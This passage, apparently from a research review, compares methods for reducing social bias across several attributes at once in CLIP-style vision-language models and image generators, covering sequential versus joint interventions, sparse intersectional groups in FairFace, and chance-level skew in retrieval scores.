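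Neither study intervenes on neurons in a VLM. Shukla and colleagues changed how image generators are prompted or debiased. Chand and colleagues tested four methods on language models. Two remove a direction from the model's internal vectors, which is closer to switching off a feature, and the other two edit weights or add instructions. Both studies support measuring untargeted attributes, but their percentages don't predict how often intervening on gender features in CLIP will affect age or race. Both also score each attribute separately, so their results could show no negative spillover even if there were a skew in groups defined by more than one attribute.

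### One attribute at a time, in sequence or jointly

Intervening on one attribute at a time needs the fewest labels and makes it easiest to tell what caused a change. This is reasonable when only one attribute is badly skewed and the joint scores don't get worse. For several attributes, researchers can apply the interventions in sequence or select features for the joint groups directly.

Setting the SAE features for gender, age and race to zero in one pass gives the same vector whatever the order. Running the whole DeBiasLens procedure three times would add avoidable reconstruction error, because each pass would mix in a newly rebuilt vector. With a mixing weight of 0.6, the direct share of the original vector would fall from 40% after one pass to 16% after two and 6.4% after three. The added error would probably do more damage than removing the selected features justifies.

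Order does matter for methods that measure the model again after each step. InterMit, which Shukla and colleagues built on BiasConnect, uses the sensitivities to choose which attribute to balance next. The user gives each attribute a weight, and the method picks the step with the largest weighted benefit. Suppose gender and age each have a weight of 0.5. If balancing gender improves gender by 0.4 but worsens age by 0.2, the weighted benefit is 0.1. If balancing ethnicity improves gender by 0.2 and age by 0.3, the weighted benefit is 0.25, so InterMit would balance ethnicity. It repeats the process until the weighted bias falls below 0.35.

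On Stable Diffusion 1.4, InterMit reached an average bias of 0.33 in an average of 2.38 steps. ITI-GEN balanced all the selected attributes, 3.15 on average, and reached 0.52. But InterMit debiased the generator by changing prompts, while ITI-GEN uses its own learned method and was not designed for more than three attributes. The comparison therefore can't show how much of InterMit's advantage came from choosing a good order for its steps.

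InterMit's prompt method has one advantage for intersectional groups, which is that when it balances two attributes, it requests every combination in equal numbers. It therefore balances the joint groups as far as the generator follows the prompts. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Two genders, three age groups and six ethnic groups need 36 prompts, so 48 pictures provide fewer than two per combination.

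Other work on image generators disagrees about how much sequential steps interfere with each other. *FairGen* (2024) warns that training a small added module for one attribute can degrade modules trained earlier, and it adds a penalty that pushes the modules toward perpendicular directions. *EquiSteer* (2026) corrects several attributes one after another during generation and reports that adding attributes did not make the others materially worse. When it corrected gender and race together, the gap from equal representation of races, again scored separately from gender, fell from 0.192 to 0.049 in one generator and from 0.237 to 0.074 in another.

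Joint methods address the combinations directly. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, briefly adjust one of CLIP's encoders for each query that seems sensitive to bias. Their method penalizes pictures from groups that are over-represented among the top candidates. For picture k, the penalty is proportional to

$$d_k=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\alpha_c^{(k)}\left(p_c-\frac1C\right)$$

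Here α_c is how strongly the picture belongs to group c, p_c is that group's share of the candidates, and C is the number of groups. The choice of groups matters in the opening example with 45 young women and 45 older men. If the groups are men and women, each has a share of 0.5, so every penalty is 0 and the method changes nothing. If the groups are the four combinations of age and gender, a young woman's picture gets a penalty of 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20, and an older woman's gets a bonus of 0.20.

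The same distinction matters when training an encoder. In *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning*, Nicollier, Pic and colleagues (2026) train image encoders so that the vectors of every group follow the same distribution. In theory, a perfect match makes the vectors independent of the group. Matching men with women, and separately young people with older people, does not guarantee this. Suppose one number in the vector is 1 for young women and older men and 0 for everyone else. In a balanced population, that number has the same distribution for both genders and for both age groups, but anyone who knows a person's age group can work out their gender from it. Nicollier and colleagues report that matching the combined groups, such as young women, reduced disparities that matching gender and age separately had missed.

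Their method includes a group in the matching term only if a training batch contains at least two pictures from it, so very small groups often drop out. This would happen with FairFace, whose two genders, seven races and nine age groups form 126 combinations. If the attributes were independent, its 86,744 training photographs would include only about 45 of Middle Eastern women over 70, and a batch of 1,000 would contain one about half the time or less.

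The same shortage of data would make it hard to select a DeBiasLens feature for each combination, and switching off as many as 126 features could remove much more than social bias. The selection rule would also have to change to compare older women with both older men and young women, so that a general feature for women or for older people didn't qualify.

Treating several attributes together doesn't always help, either. *FairEnc* (2026) debiases the encoders of a VLM that detects glaucoma, an eye disease, and tests combinations of race, gender, ethnicity and language. Treating gender and ethnicity together worked better than treating each alone, but treating race and language together worked worse. Treating all four together still gave good results overall. The choice of which attributes to combine therefore needs testing in each model.

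Chance also has a larger effect on joint scores. When 1,000 results are divided among 126 groups, the target is about eight pictures per group. Even if the search drew at random from a balanced collection, the largest group would typically have about 16, for a MaxSkew of around 70. The 14 combinations of gender and race would score about 18. Researchers could start with pairs of attributes, compare the joint scores with this chance level and with random active features, and also report the smallest group's share. They would then need to select joint features only for combinations that remain skewed after the interventions on single attributes.
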